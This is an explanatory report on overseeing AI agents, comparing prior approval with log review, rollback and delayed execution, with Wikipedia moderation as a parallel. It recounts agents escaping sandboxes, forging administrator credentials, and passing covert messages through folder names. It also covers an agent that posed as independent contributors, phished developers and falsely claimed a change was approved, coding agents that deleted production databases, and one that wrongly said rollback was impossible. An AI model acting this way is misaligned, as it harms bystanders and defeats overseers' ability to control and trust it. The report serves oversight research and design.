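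The delay did less harm than it might have because the agent did little with its access, but it still undermined OpenAI's case for running the training at all. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said it had relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring to detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the breach, but detection alone didn't end it.

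After stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1, while it checked the repair and tested the system further. Kahn (2026) observed in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

### Halting output within 35 seconds

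In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system, also called Control Room, designed to stop work faster. The system connects all the research work in which the company runs its models. Once somebody decides to pause or stop a job, it halts the model's output within 35 seconds.

Control Room acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher didn't build a stop function into her own program. 日本時事新聞 reports that the 35-second delay comes from a temporary store of permissions, which the system has to refresh before it detects that one has been withdrawn. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, model output stops too. OpenAI recommends this "fail closed" rule to developers of cybersecurity agents, but it means that a fault in one system can halt a great deal of harmless research.

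People could never realistically have approved this work one action at a time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers safeguards from training to public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that one of the company's reasons for strict controls on research is that training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on a mathematical problem. If each agent took 6 actions a minute and an approver needed 16 seconds per request, the median for a short description in Hossain and colleagues' study, OpenAI would need 16,000 people approving without a break.

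OpenAI relies less on isolation when staff use models for ordinary work, because the models can then reach the internet, the company's internal chat and its source code. It generally requires employees who use Codex to have auto-review switched on. It also monitors all use of its most advanced models, so the monitor may still catch a harmful sequence of actions if each one passes auto-review.

Stopping a run requires software that can identify which requests belong to it. This is harder with outside customers, whose own programs may send each request separately. Under its *misalignment monitoring* rules for developers, OpenAI can block a conversation from continuing if the customer uses certain features that identify the next request as part of it. Without those features, OpenAI still monitors requests made through its Responses interface and can send alerts, but it doesn't stop the conversation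 automatically, so the customer has to. This system doesn't cover the separate Chat Completions interface, though other safety checks apply there.

The 35 seconds also start only once somebody has decided to intervene. On July 19, the delay between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs was more than 500 times as long. A faster switch would have shortened that delay only slightly unless someone had also decided to use it sooner, and the 30-minute rule is meant to make that decision happen sooner. Halting a model's output also doesn't undo changes its agents have already made, and the July 19 clean-up continued into the next day.

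## The UK AI Security Institute incident: one approver and one log review

A few days after OpenAI's clean-up, agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, also began acting against real people on the internet. One of the agents' actions needed a person's approval, and AISI later reviewed the logs of every run, so both forms of oversight applied to the same events.

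AISI was testing how well AI models can attack computer networks. Its agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a cyber range, which is a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that guard against misuse, to measure the most the models could do. No one approved the agents' actions, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the runs live.

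Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In several runs, AISI had given the agent the wrong instructions, which led it to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

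### A code change that needed approval

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a public program called myNetwork would lead it to its target. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* traces the mistake to the developer's e-mail address, which happened to use a domain that the agent had already seen inside the test network. The agent hid malicious code in a change to the program and asked the project's maintainer to accept the change.

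The maintainer controlled merges to the project on GitHub and so had the power of a synchronous approver. But nobody at AISI had arranged this, and the agent was posing as a human contributor.

A bystander posted a public warning that the change contained malware. Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to work on. The agent denied the claim, then used a second account to pose as an independent engineer who had found nothing wrong. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him judge it, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons".

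During the argument, the agent replaced the malicious code with a new variant and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A maintainer who had read the first version and believed that claim could have merged the second without reading it. The corrected invoice raised the same problem, but here the agent itself changed the item while it was awaiting approval.

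The agent also sent malicious e-mails to the maintainer and another developer, partly to obtain login details that would have let it merge the change itself. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) describes, it also left a message falsely telling later AI agents that the change had been approved. The agent couldn't have merged the change on GitHub with that message, but it could have with a stolen login, so the approval step depended on the security of the maintainer's account.

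While the change awaited approval, the agent could still do everything else, as the parallel branches could in Khan's tests. The maintainer's refusal kept the code out of myNetwork but had no effect on any e-mail already sent or fake account already created.

### The alert and the review of every run

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's record within minutes and soon found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had taken more than five hours after the July 19 alert to begin stopping its runs.

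In the timing condition, *d* and *s* together were under an hour, but *r* was about three days for the earliest actions. AISI says its security team found the traffic afterwards through general monitoring. The alert was also partly luck, because the agent was using Tor to get past some of GitHub's network restrictions, and the Tor traffic set off the alarm, not the fake accounts or the malicious code. AISI doesn't say how soon it would have noticed the same actions over an ordinary connection.

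Over the following hours and days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs, using software to scan the transcripts and experts to read them. If AISI had instead spot-checked five runs chosen at random, it would have had a 35% chance of seeing at least one of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions, and a 4% chance of seeing the worst one.

The full review found conduct that outsiders could not have reconstructed. One agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A reviewer who read only a later run would have seen an agent using an account without learning where the account came from. OpenAI's argument for reading whole runs therefore also applies to reading runs together when they share a task and an internet connection.

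| What agents did | Effect of the maintainer's refusal | Effect of the log review |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed malicious code for a public program | Kept the code out | Showed who was behind it |
| Sent malicious messages and files to developers | None | Came after they were sent, but let AISI contact the people affected |
| Planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools | None | Let AISI and GitHub remove what was left |
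| Left accounts and instructions for later agents | None | Revealed the link between runs and let GitHub clean up |

The maintainer's decision did the most to prevent harm, because people who installed the altered program could have had their computers compromised before AISI noticed. Log review could only limit the consequences of the other actions. Warning someone who has received a malicious file is at best a compensating action, and it helps only if the warning arrives before they open the file.

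These attempts failed, so the delay appears to have caused little damage. In October, AISI (2026) still reported no real-world harm, though there were some contained effects. When a suspicious user tested some of the malicious code in an isolated environment, the agent briefly had access to that environment. On an ordinary computer, the same test could have exposed the user's files.

A log review can also miss entire runs. AISI knew which 122 runs it had to read, but Anthropic had to search for four separate incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three of the incidents. The fourth, from January, was in a set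 of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the search had overlooked. Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting material for an outside reviewer. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious. AISI has also been auditing its older evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

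### Why the maintainer may have succeeded

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, while this maintainer refused the only malicious change in the incident. One refusal can't establish a rate, since someone who refused as rarely as the testers would still have refused this change about one time in seven. But the maintainer's situation differed from the testers' in ways that could plausibly have helped.

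The maintainer had created the project and so, unlike the testers, knew roughly what a repair to it should look like and had a reputation to lose if the program infected its users.

Such requests were probably also rare. In its false message, the agent called the change number 3. GitHub numbers a project's requests and reported problems in sequence, so the maintainer may have handled very few before and had little chance to develop approval fatigue. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the testers did badly even before they had time to tire.

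The maintainer also had more time to decide. The timeline in AISI's diagram covers 34.5 hours, whereas Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically decided within about half a minute. The maintainer could leave the request unanswered for as long as necessary because, unlike a permission prompt, it wasn't holding up anyone's work.

Demir's warning may have mattered most. AISI credits human review with catching the code, but according to Reuters, the student, Demir, had spotted it first. Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer, so it is unknown whether they would have refused the change without the warning. Once warned, the maintainer only had to decide whether a specific accusation was true, rather than search an ordinary-looking change for something wrong.

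Most people who approve an agent's actions get no such help, because a permission prompt appears on one person's screen, whereas anyone can see a proposed change on GitHub. A company could get some of the same benefit by having a second person or a model look for reasons to refuse. The public setting also helped the agent by letting it invent a supporter to argue against Demir. A second opinion is much less useful if the approver can't tell whether it comes from somebody independent.

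### A narrow margin

AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier", and it doesn't treat the outcome as proof that its arrangements worked. Demir found the malicious change by chance and nearly talked himself out of his warning. A more capable agent might have hidden the code better or answered him more convincingly.

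AISI concluded that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Ciaran Martin, founder of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, defended the experiment as reasonable practice but agreed that such monitoring should have been running from the start. Willison put more weight on the open internet connection. He found the attacks entirely unsurprising given that connection and the missing filters.

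AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to restrict internet access, monitor evaluations in real time and reconsider how it designs them before it resumed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing.

Real-time monitoring fills the gap left by the maintainer and the log review. An automated check can hold back an e-mail before it goes out, including one to someone who doesn't know an agent is involved. But the check has to recognise the e-mail as harmful, and AISI's follow-up research suggests it may not always do so.

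Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the recorded run in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They summarised it up to the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious change, edited the summary, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation without internet access. The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even after 16 such edits, the model continued the attack in every sample. But when the researchers asked it directly under the same conditions, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm.

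A supervisor who questions an agent before approving its plan could therefore get a correct answer and still be wrong to rely on it. Clear prohibitions work better, but not perfectly. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need it. When Järviniemi and colleagues added an instruction not to attack to the edited summary, the model stopped in 22 of 25 samples. They point out that developers would normally put such a rule in the agent's main instructions, where the model might be more likely to follow it.

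The agents' written reasoning was also unreliable. Mythos 5 often wrote, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. For example, it wrote that a project containing instructions for an AI coding tool must belong to an AI agent, but human programmers often use such files too. A monitor that accepts this reasoning will conclude that nobody is at risk. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason. Searching the reasoning for admissions of harm is not enough either, because between 43% and 89% of the simulated runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

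Withholding the agent's explanations from the monitor, as Anthropic does in Claude Code, avoids this problem but also discards useful evidence. In the record of the real attack, investigators found Mythos 5 reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", which helped them work out what the model had understood about its situation. A monitor that ignores such text would have missed this evidence.

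## Undoing what an agent has done: rollback systems and their limits

A reviewer who finds a mistake in a log needs a way to repair it. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes building repair tools into the software that carries out an agent's actions. The paper argues that people struggle to check code before it runs, and that judging the result is often much easier. It compares judging the result to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but concedes that for something like an audit report it may be better to check the process.

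Letting the agent act first is risky, so GoEX lets the user undo an action if she dislikes the result. For actions that can't be undone, *damage confinement* limits in advance what the agent can reach. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not let the agent deal with her bank. In Christiano's terms, damage confinement lowers *ρ*, the most damage a single decision can do.

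GoEX can undo an action by running a reverse command or restoring a saved state. A language model writes the reverse commands, such as one that deletes a message the agent has just posted. GoEX can test reverse commands for files and databases in an isolated copy. For web services, it records whether each command worked, so the model should get each one wrong only once. To save earlier states, GoEX stores versions of files in Git and holds database changes in an unfinished transaction until the user accepts or cancels them. This guarantees that the old data can be restored, but other people may have to wait to change the same data.

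A later experiment also favours saved copies. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes changing an agent's own instructions and then trying to restore its earlier behaviour. Putting back a saved copy worked, but an undo written by a model did not, scoring about 0.16 lower on a measure of agreement with the original agent. However, the model had to write the undo without seeing the old instructions, which is harder than reversing a command it can read.

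To confine damage, GoEX simply searched the user's request for the name of a service and released only the login for that service. An agent asked to post on Slack, a workplace chat service, would get no access to the user's bank account, but it could still send the wrong message to the wrong colleague. Patil and colleagues didn't measure how often their undo feature worked or how much harm confinement prevented. Several groups have since built and tested rollback systems for agents.

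### How a rollback works

Suppose an agent is cleaning up a conference's registration list. It mistakes two people named Maria Santos for one person and deletes the second record. It then gives the second woman's badge number to somebody else, updates the headcount in a spreadsheet on its own machine, and releases her hotel room.

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of the agent's files and running programs at one moment. Restoring it brings back the old spreadsheet, but Maria's record stays deleted because the registration database runs on another company's servers. To repair the database, the software needs a log of the agent's changes and a way to reverse each one, starting with the latest. The order matters because two people can't have the same badge number. The software has to take Maria's number back from its new owner before it can restore her record.

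The hotel room needs a compensating action, such as a new booking. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach to the *saga*, which the computer scientists Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each one with a compensating step. If the job fails partway, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines these methods. It takes snapshots of the agent's own machine between tool calls. When the agent changes a remote database, Planarian also saves the affected rows in the same transaction, so a crash can't leave a change without the information needed to reverse it. During a rollback, it reverses the database changes and then restores the local snapshot. The agent keeps its memory of what it tried, along with a note that its surroundings have gone back to an earlier state, so that it doesn't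 repeat the same mistake.

Guo and colleagues measured how much time Planarian adds by replaying recorded agent actions with and without it. The runs with Planarian, which included a snapshot after every call and a rollback at the end, took 1% longer for nine system-administration tasks, less than 3% longer for 16 software-configuration tasks and 3% longer for 50 database tasks. An earlier system, described in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), added 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. Even 1.8 seconds is short compared with the time an agent can spend waiting for approval.

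Rollback works best when the snapshot covers everything that matters. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to earlier points scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't, although some of the gain came from the snapshots' effect on the game's timing. Outside a game, coverage is the main limitation. Planarian can reverse remote changes only in SQL databases, a common type, and relies on nobody else changing the same data. It blocks requests that it can't undo. In the conference example, it could restore the record and the spreadsheet, but it would have blocked the request to release the hotel room.

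*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents' memory and stored state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27. Mechanisms for undoing effects outside the agent, such as payments, were even rarer.

### When the log can't show what happened

Undoing the actions in a log also requires knowing which of them took effect. Suppose the agent asks the hotel for a refund and the hotel pays it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent's log shows only a failed request. If the agent asks again, the hotel may pay twice.

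*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle a lost confirmation in 12 business tasks, including a wire transfer and a subscription renewal. Agents completed 2,880 pairs of trials, each with one normal trial and one in which the confirmation was lost. They succeeded in 83.5% of the normal trials. In the pairs where they had succeeded normally, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time.

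Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53% of trials. Keeping their own log of attempted changes barely helped, with duplicates in 52%, because they couldn't tell from the log whether the other system had acted. Sending a unique key with each request was the reliable remedy, because it let the receiving service recognise a repeat. There were no duplicates in the three tasks where the service supported such keys.

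The main test used two small, old models, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often current agents would make this mistake. But even a better model couldn't determine from its own log whether the hotel had paid. It would have to query the hotel's system, which would be possible only if that system offered a way to check.

A rollback can also lead to duplicate actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier point may repeat its external actions unless the software has recorded which ones it already released. If the conference organiser rolls the agent back to just before it e-mailed the caterer, the caterer may get the same order twice.

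### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Whether a person can rely on log review depends on what kind of repair is possible for each action.

| Kind of action | Conference example | What a repair can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent deletes a registration, and a full copy exists | The organiser restores the record exactly |
| Compensable | The agent releases a hotel room | The organiser books another room, perhaps at a higher price |
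| Irreversible | The agent e-mails attendees' medical needs to a sponsor | The organiser can ask the sponsor to delete the e-mail, but can't make anyone forget it |

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: somebody saved the full earlier state, whoever is responsible for the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A detailed log might satisfy only the first condition.

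The third condition can fail at any time after the action, so a reversible action can become irreversible before anyone reads the log. If Maria checks her registration, finds it gone and cancels her flight, restoring the record won't undo the cancellation.

Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible. This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible, because Waghmare and Sufi counted each tool once, while Anthropic counted every call, and agents spend much of their time reading and editing files.

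The labels are also drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance and agreed with 75 of the 148 labels he rated. He chose a more serious class for 67 and a less serious one for 6. Some disagreements were about whether to assume that outsiders would notice a change.

A tool's name isn't always enough to tell whether its action can be undone. In one test, closing a browser tab in Safari destroyed unsaved text in a simple text box, while Chromium and Firefox restored the text when the tab was reopened. None of the three restored text from a more elaborate editor. A rule that lets agents close tabs without asking would therefore lose some users' work but not others'.

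### Why long runs are harder to undo

In the earlier example, an agent took 180 more steps after its mistake before anybody read the log. If each step is 99% likely to be reversible, which is close to Anthropic's figure, and the steps are independent, the chance that all 180 are reversible is 0.99^180, or about 16%. For 10 steps, it is about 90%.

The independence assumption can make long runs look worse than they are, because irreversible actions tend to cluster. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten, the agent only edits files with a full version history, so every step is reversible. In the tenth, it writes to customers, and one step in ten is irreversible. On average, 99% of steps are still reversible, but now about 90% of runs are fully reversible even after 180 steps. A manager who knows which kind of run she is starting could review the logs of file edits afterwards and require approval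 for messages to customers.

Long runs are also harder to undo than the assumption implies, because the steps after a mistake often build on it. Once the agent has merged the two Marias, it may base the catering order, the seating plan and the badges on the wrong headcount. Each of these is reversible on its own, but the reviewer has to find them all and reverse them in the right order. The calculation also assumes that a reversible step stays reversible, but the caterer may have bought the food by the time she reads the log.

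An irreversible step isn't necessarily harmful. If the agent sends a correct confirmation to another attendee, nobody needs to take it back. The 16% is the chance of restoring everything exactly, and the organiser often doesn't need a full restoration.

Undoing an agent's change can also erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having a simulated colleague edit a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A program that merged the versions kept the colleague's work in all eight, but removed the agent's edit only in the four where the colleague had worked on a different paragraph. Where both had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

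In Git, if a colleague had saved a newer version, a command meant to undo the agent's change removed the colleague's version from the project's current history and left the agent's in place. These were small tests designed to expose such problems, so they can't show how often this happens in real projects. But a colleague is more likely to have changed something if someone undoes the agent's change after two hours rather than two minutes.

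Returning to an old snapshot also discards the agent's good work. If only 5 of the 180 later steps depended on the mistake, the organiser must either lose the other 175 or pick out the 5 by hand. The longer she waits, the more good work a full rollback discards, until she may prefer to leave a small mistake in place.

One solution is to divide the run into short batches. According to *POLAR*, a system called STRATUS does this when it repairs cloud services. It saves the state before each batch of changes, measures how severe the fault is afterwards, and keeps or reverses the batch. This limits how much good work a rollback can destroy, but it works only for mistakes that the measurement detects at once. For example, a severity score for the conference database wouldn't show that there were two Marias.

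### A code contribution that others had copied

The unauthorised code contribution from OpenAI's long-running model shows that withdrawing a contribution quickly can achieve little. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had found a better way to lower the learning rate during training. It followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub instead of OpenAI's instructions, although it took an hour to find a way out of its restricted environment.

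OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive record-setting entries cite the submission, each with fewer training steps than the one before. One came from another AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found the submission and built on it.

Closing the submission removed it from consideration, but the idea remained in other contestants' entries. They had done nothing wrong, and asking them to withdraw their entries would also have destroyed their own improvements. The harm was small because the idea was a useful training method. If the model had published a password, OpenAI could have changed it, but there would have been no comparable remedy for a trade secret or someone's medical history.

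### Cleaning up after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had more control over the systems its agents damaged during the Hugging Face incident because it owned many of them. Even so, it couldn't simply reverse the agents' actions one by one.

The agents had taken over an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and in doing so obtained a signing key, which lets its holder create login passes that the service accepts as genuine. On July 19, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found the key material and the code for forging passes, which earlier agents had left in a part of the service's storage that anyone on the network could read. The new agents used both to make themselves administrators.

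Deleting the agents' accounts would therefore not have been enough. As long as an agent could find the key, it could create a new administrator pass whenever it needed one.

Early on July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages. The company also wiped the machines it knew to be compromised and began rebuilding a whole cluster of computers, a database and the storage systems. When intruders have had administrator access, rebuilding can be safer than reversing every recorded action, because the log may not include everything they did. But rebuilding also erases anything else on those systems that isn't saved elsewhere.

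The agents had also replaced a trusted piece of software in the service's storage with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other program had used the replacement. If one had, staff would also have had to trace and check that program's output.

Rebuilding a server also doesn't remove what a model has learned. On July 8, three days after OpenAI took the damaged service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, agents found a new way to leave each other messages, by writing them into folder names. The model behind these agents had been in training while the earlier message board was in use, so it may have learned the habit there. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and of others derived from it.

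### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code. The agent deleted his live production database after he had told it to make no changes. According to Fortune (2025), when he asked about recovering the data, the agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered it anyway. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", although the agent had told him all versions of the database were gone.

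An agent's statement about what can be undone is therefore no more reliable than its other reports. In this case the error was in the safer direction, since Lemkin tried the rollback and lost only time. Another user might have believed the agent and started rebuilding the database by hand, and the new records would have made a later rollback harder.

Replit's rollback also removed more than the agent's changes. According to Replit's terms, as quoted by The Stack, going back to an earlier point removes edits by the user as well as the agent, database changes and the agent's conversation history. After the incident, Replit said it would improve its rollback system and automatically keep development databases separate from production ones. The separation may help more than the better rollback, because an agent experimenting in a development database can't delete live data by mistake.

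The deletion at Railway in April 2026, which led the company to extend its 48-hour delay, was harder to repair. It affected PocketOS, a customer that makes booking software for car rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test system when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, because Railway kept them in the same place. PocketOS's newest usable copy was three months old.

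Crane noticed almost at once and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. In the timing condition, *r* and *d* were tiny, and *s* accounted for nearly all the delay. On Saturday, drivers were arriving to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, but the payment system was still charging them.

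Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. Crane announced the recovery on April 27, three days after the deletion. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but he doesn't say whether the recovered data came from them. He also says the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

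The company therefore got its database back, but too late to prevent Saturday's disruption. Judged by the data alone, *v* was close to 1. For the drivers at the rental desks, however, the correction window had closed before Railway could say whether recovery was possible. By the time the data was recovered, PocketOS had been working from an old copy for about two days, so anyone restoring the recovered data had to avoid erasing the bookings made in the meantime.

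Both victims had also complained to large audiences, and both companies' chief executives had responded personally. A less prominent customer might not have been as lucky. Another Railway customer lost a volume through the same interface on April 13. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

### Delaying an action until someone can stop it

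Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) presents the extended 48-hour deletion delay as protection against faulty scripts and overeager agents. The agent can still request a deletion and keep working, but a person who reads the log within that time can cancel the deletion.

*Delayed execution* of this kind gives people time to cancel an action they could not otherwise correct. It is particularly useful for e-mail, which nobody can reliably recall once it is sent. If the software holds an agent's message in an outbox, cancelling it is as easy as restoring a file, and the recipient never knows about it.

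A delay before an action takes effect has to be long enough for someone to review the action and cancel it. If an agent writes to a customer at six in the evening and the manager reads the log at nine the next morning, a message held for an hour will have gone out long before she sees it. The delay would have to be at least 15 hours, plus the time she needs to notice the problem and cancel the message. Most customers would accept that for a newsletter, but not for an answer to an urgent question.

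A veto window also gives no protection when the manager is ill, because messages go out unless she objects. If they wait for her approval instead, she can approve a whole evening's worth together the next morning with the log of the run beside them, which gives her more context than separate prompts would.

An automated check can also use the delay. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds all of an agent's outgoing actions until the task is complete, then checks them together. In the meantime, the agent edits a private copy of its files, so it can build on its own changes without affecting anyone else's. If the check fails, Cordon discards the copy and cancels the held actions.

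Checking at the end lets the software check how the steps fit together. In one of their examples, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a password-like key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the summary may reveal the key. Cordon tracks where the summary came from, so it can hold back the message. OpenAI's monitor has to detect such a sequence before the last step takes effect, whereas Cordon can wait until the last step is available to check.

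Chen and colleagues tried Cordon on 45 tasks in which an agent would otherwise do something harmful, and it stopped the harmful action in all of them. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14, missed it in 26 and detected it too late in the other 5. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves, around five kinds of risk that Cordon was designed to address, so it would probably miss some harmful actions of other kinds. They also tested rollback on only five failed runs, though the agent resumed its work correctly in all 15 tests.

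Delaying an agent's actions is hardest in long runs, which are also the hardest to undo. An agent can edit a private copy of a file for hours, but some tasks depend on replies from other people. If the conference agent's e-mail to a speaker is held, it can't find out which day she prefers, so it must either wait or build the programme on a guess. Held actions can also go out of date. Ten more people may register while a catering order is held, so the software has to check the facts again before releasing it, as it would for a payment approved that morning.

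The delay also has to cover every way of causing the same result. Railway's delay did not do this when PocketOS lost its database. Delaying the deletion of the database would have been of limited use if its backups had still appeared to vanish immediately, so Railway now delays deleting backups too.

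## Wikipedia edits and stock orders: two fields that have tried both forms

Long before AI agents existed, people had to choose between approving work beforehand and checking it later. Wikipedia and the stock market are useful to compare because they differ so much in how long a mistake can be undone. An editor can restore an old version of an article years later, but a trade normally binds both sides as soon as it happens.

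### How Wikipedia handles an edit

Anyone can change most Wikipedia articles, even without an account. On most language editions, including the English one, changes appear immediately. Wikipedia keeps every version of every article and records who made each change, so an editor who finds a bad change can revert it, restoring the previous version with a click. This process is asynchronous review, with the article's history as the action log.

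Some Wikipedia editions use software called FlaggedRevs to require prior approval for changes by the editors they trust least. Changes by trusted editors appear immediately. A change by a newcomer or by someone without an account joins a queue, and the public sees the last approved version until a volunteer approves, corrects or reverts the change. On German Wikipedia, an account becomes trusted automatically after 300 edits and 30 comments explaining them.

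The newcomer can keep writing while she waits, because FlaggedRevs only delays when her changes appear to readers. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Rewriting PendingChangesBot from PHP to Python* describes a looser mode that editions can also choose. In that mode, every change appears at once, and volunteers use the approve button only to mark what they have checked.

By April 2017, 24 Wikipedia editions had turned on FlaggedRevs. The Wikimedia Foundation then stopped new installations because of technical problems and the staff time they took. English Wikipedia uses a similar tool on a much smaller scale.

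### The study of 17 editions

Many Wikipedians feared that requiring approval would deter newcomers and overload experienced editors. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, tested such fears on 17 of the 24 editions, leaving out those with too little activity or incomplete records. For each edition, they fitted one trend to the 12 months before it switched on FlaggedRevs and another to the 12 months after, then looked for a jump or a change of slope at the switch. They counted an edit as bad if someone reverted it.

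The editions range in size from German to Interlingua, so the researchers measured every change in standard deviations of that edition's own monthly figures. A change of 1 is about as large as an ordinary month-to-month swing. The table gives the immediate jump.

| Monthly count | Editors without accounts | First-time registered editors | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edits that the public could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
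| All bad edits, visible or not | −0.54 | +0.02 | −0.40 |
| All edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

Visible damage fell by a large and statistically significant amount. Some of the fall follows from the design, since nobody outside the community sees an edit while it waits for approval. But volunteers could have approved bad edits, and the result means that they seldom approved one that another editor later reverted. The measure doesn't include bad edits that they approved and nobody noticed.

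Requiring approval hardly changed the share of edits that others reverted, so it didn't lead people to edit better. Some researchers had expected newcomers to take more care once they knew that someone would check their work.

The study found little support for the fears either. Editors without accounts seem to have contributed somewhat less, though Tran and colleagues are cautious about this result because they ran many tests. Newcomers came back almost as often as before. Among registered newcomers whose first edits never appeared, the model predicted that 67% would edit again within 60 days under the old system, with a 2% drop under FlaggedRevs.

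"Little support" does not rule out real harm. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a jump of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. It also had no comparison group of editions that never used FlaggedRevs, so something else that changed at the same time may have affected the results. That is less likely because the 17 editions started using FlaggedRevs on different dates.

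The average may also hide a difference between editions that review edits quickly and those that review them slowly. When the study appeared, the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours on German Wikipedia, which had almost 20,000 reviewers, and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia, which had about 2,400. Newcomers' experiences differ greatly between such waits, and FlaggedRevs doesn't notify them of the decision in either case.

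### Queues and reverts

According to German Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* (2024), volunteers reviewed half of the edits in the fast queue within 29 minutes, but a few waited so long that the average was nearly 27 hours. One in twenty took more than three and a half days. On the day of the count, 7,579 of about 2.9 million articles had changes pending. These automatic statistics may be unreliable, since the Hungarian edition's version was both confusing and wrong, according to a bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator.

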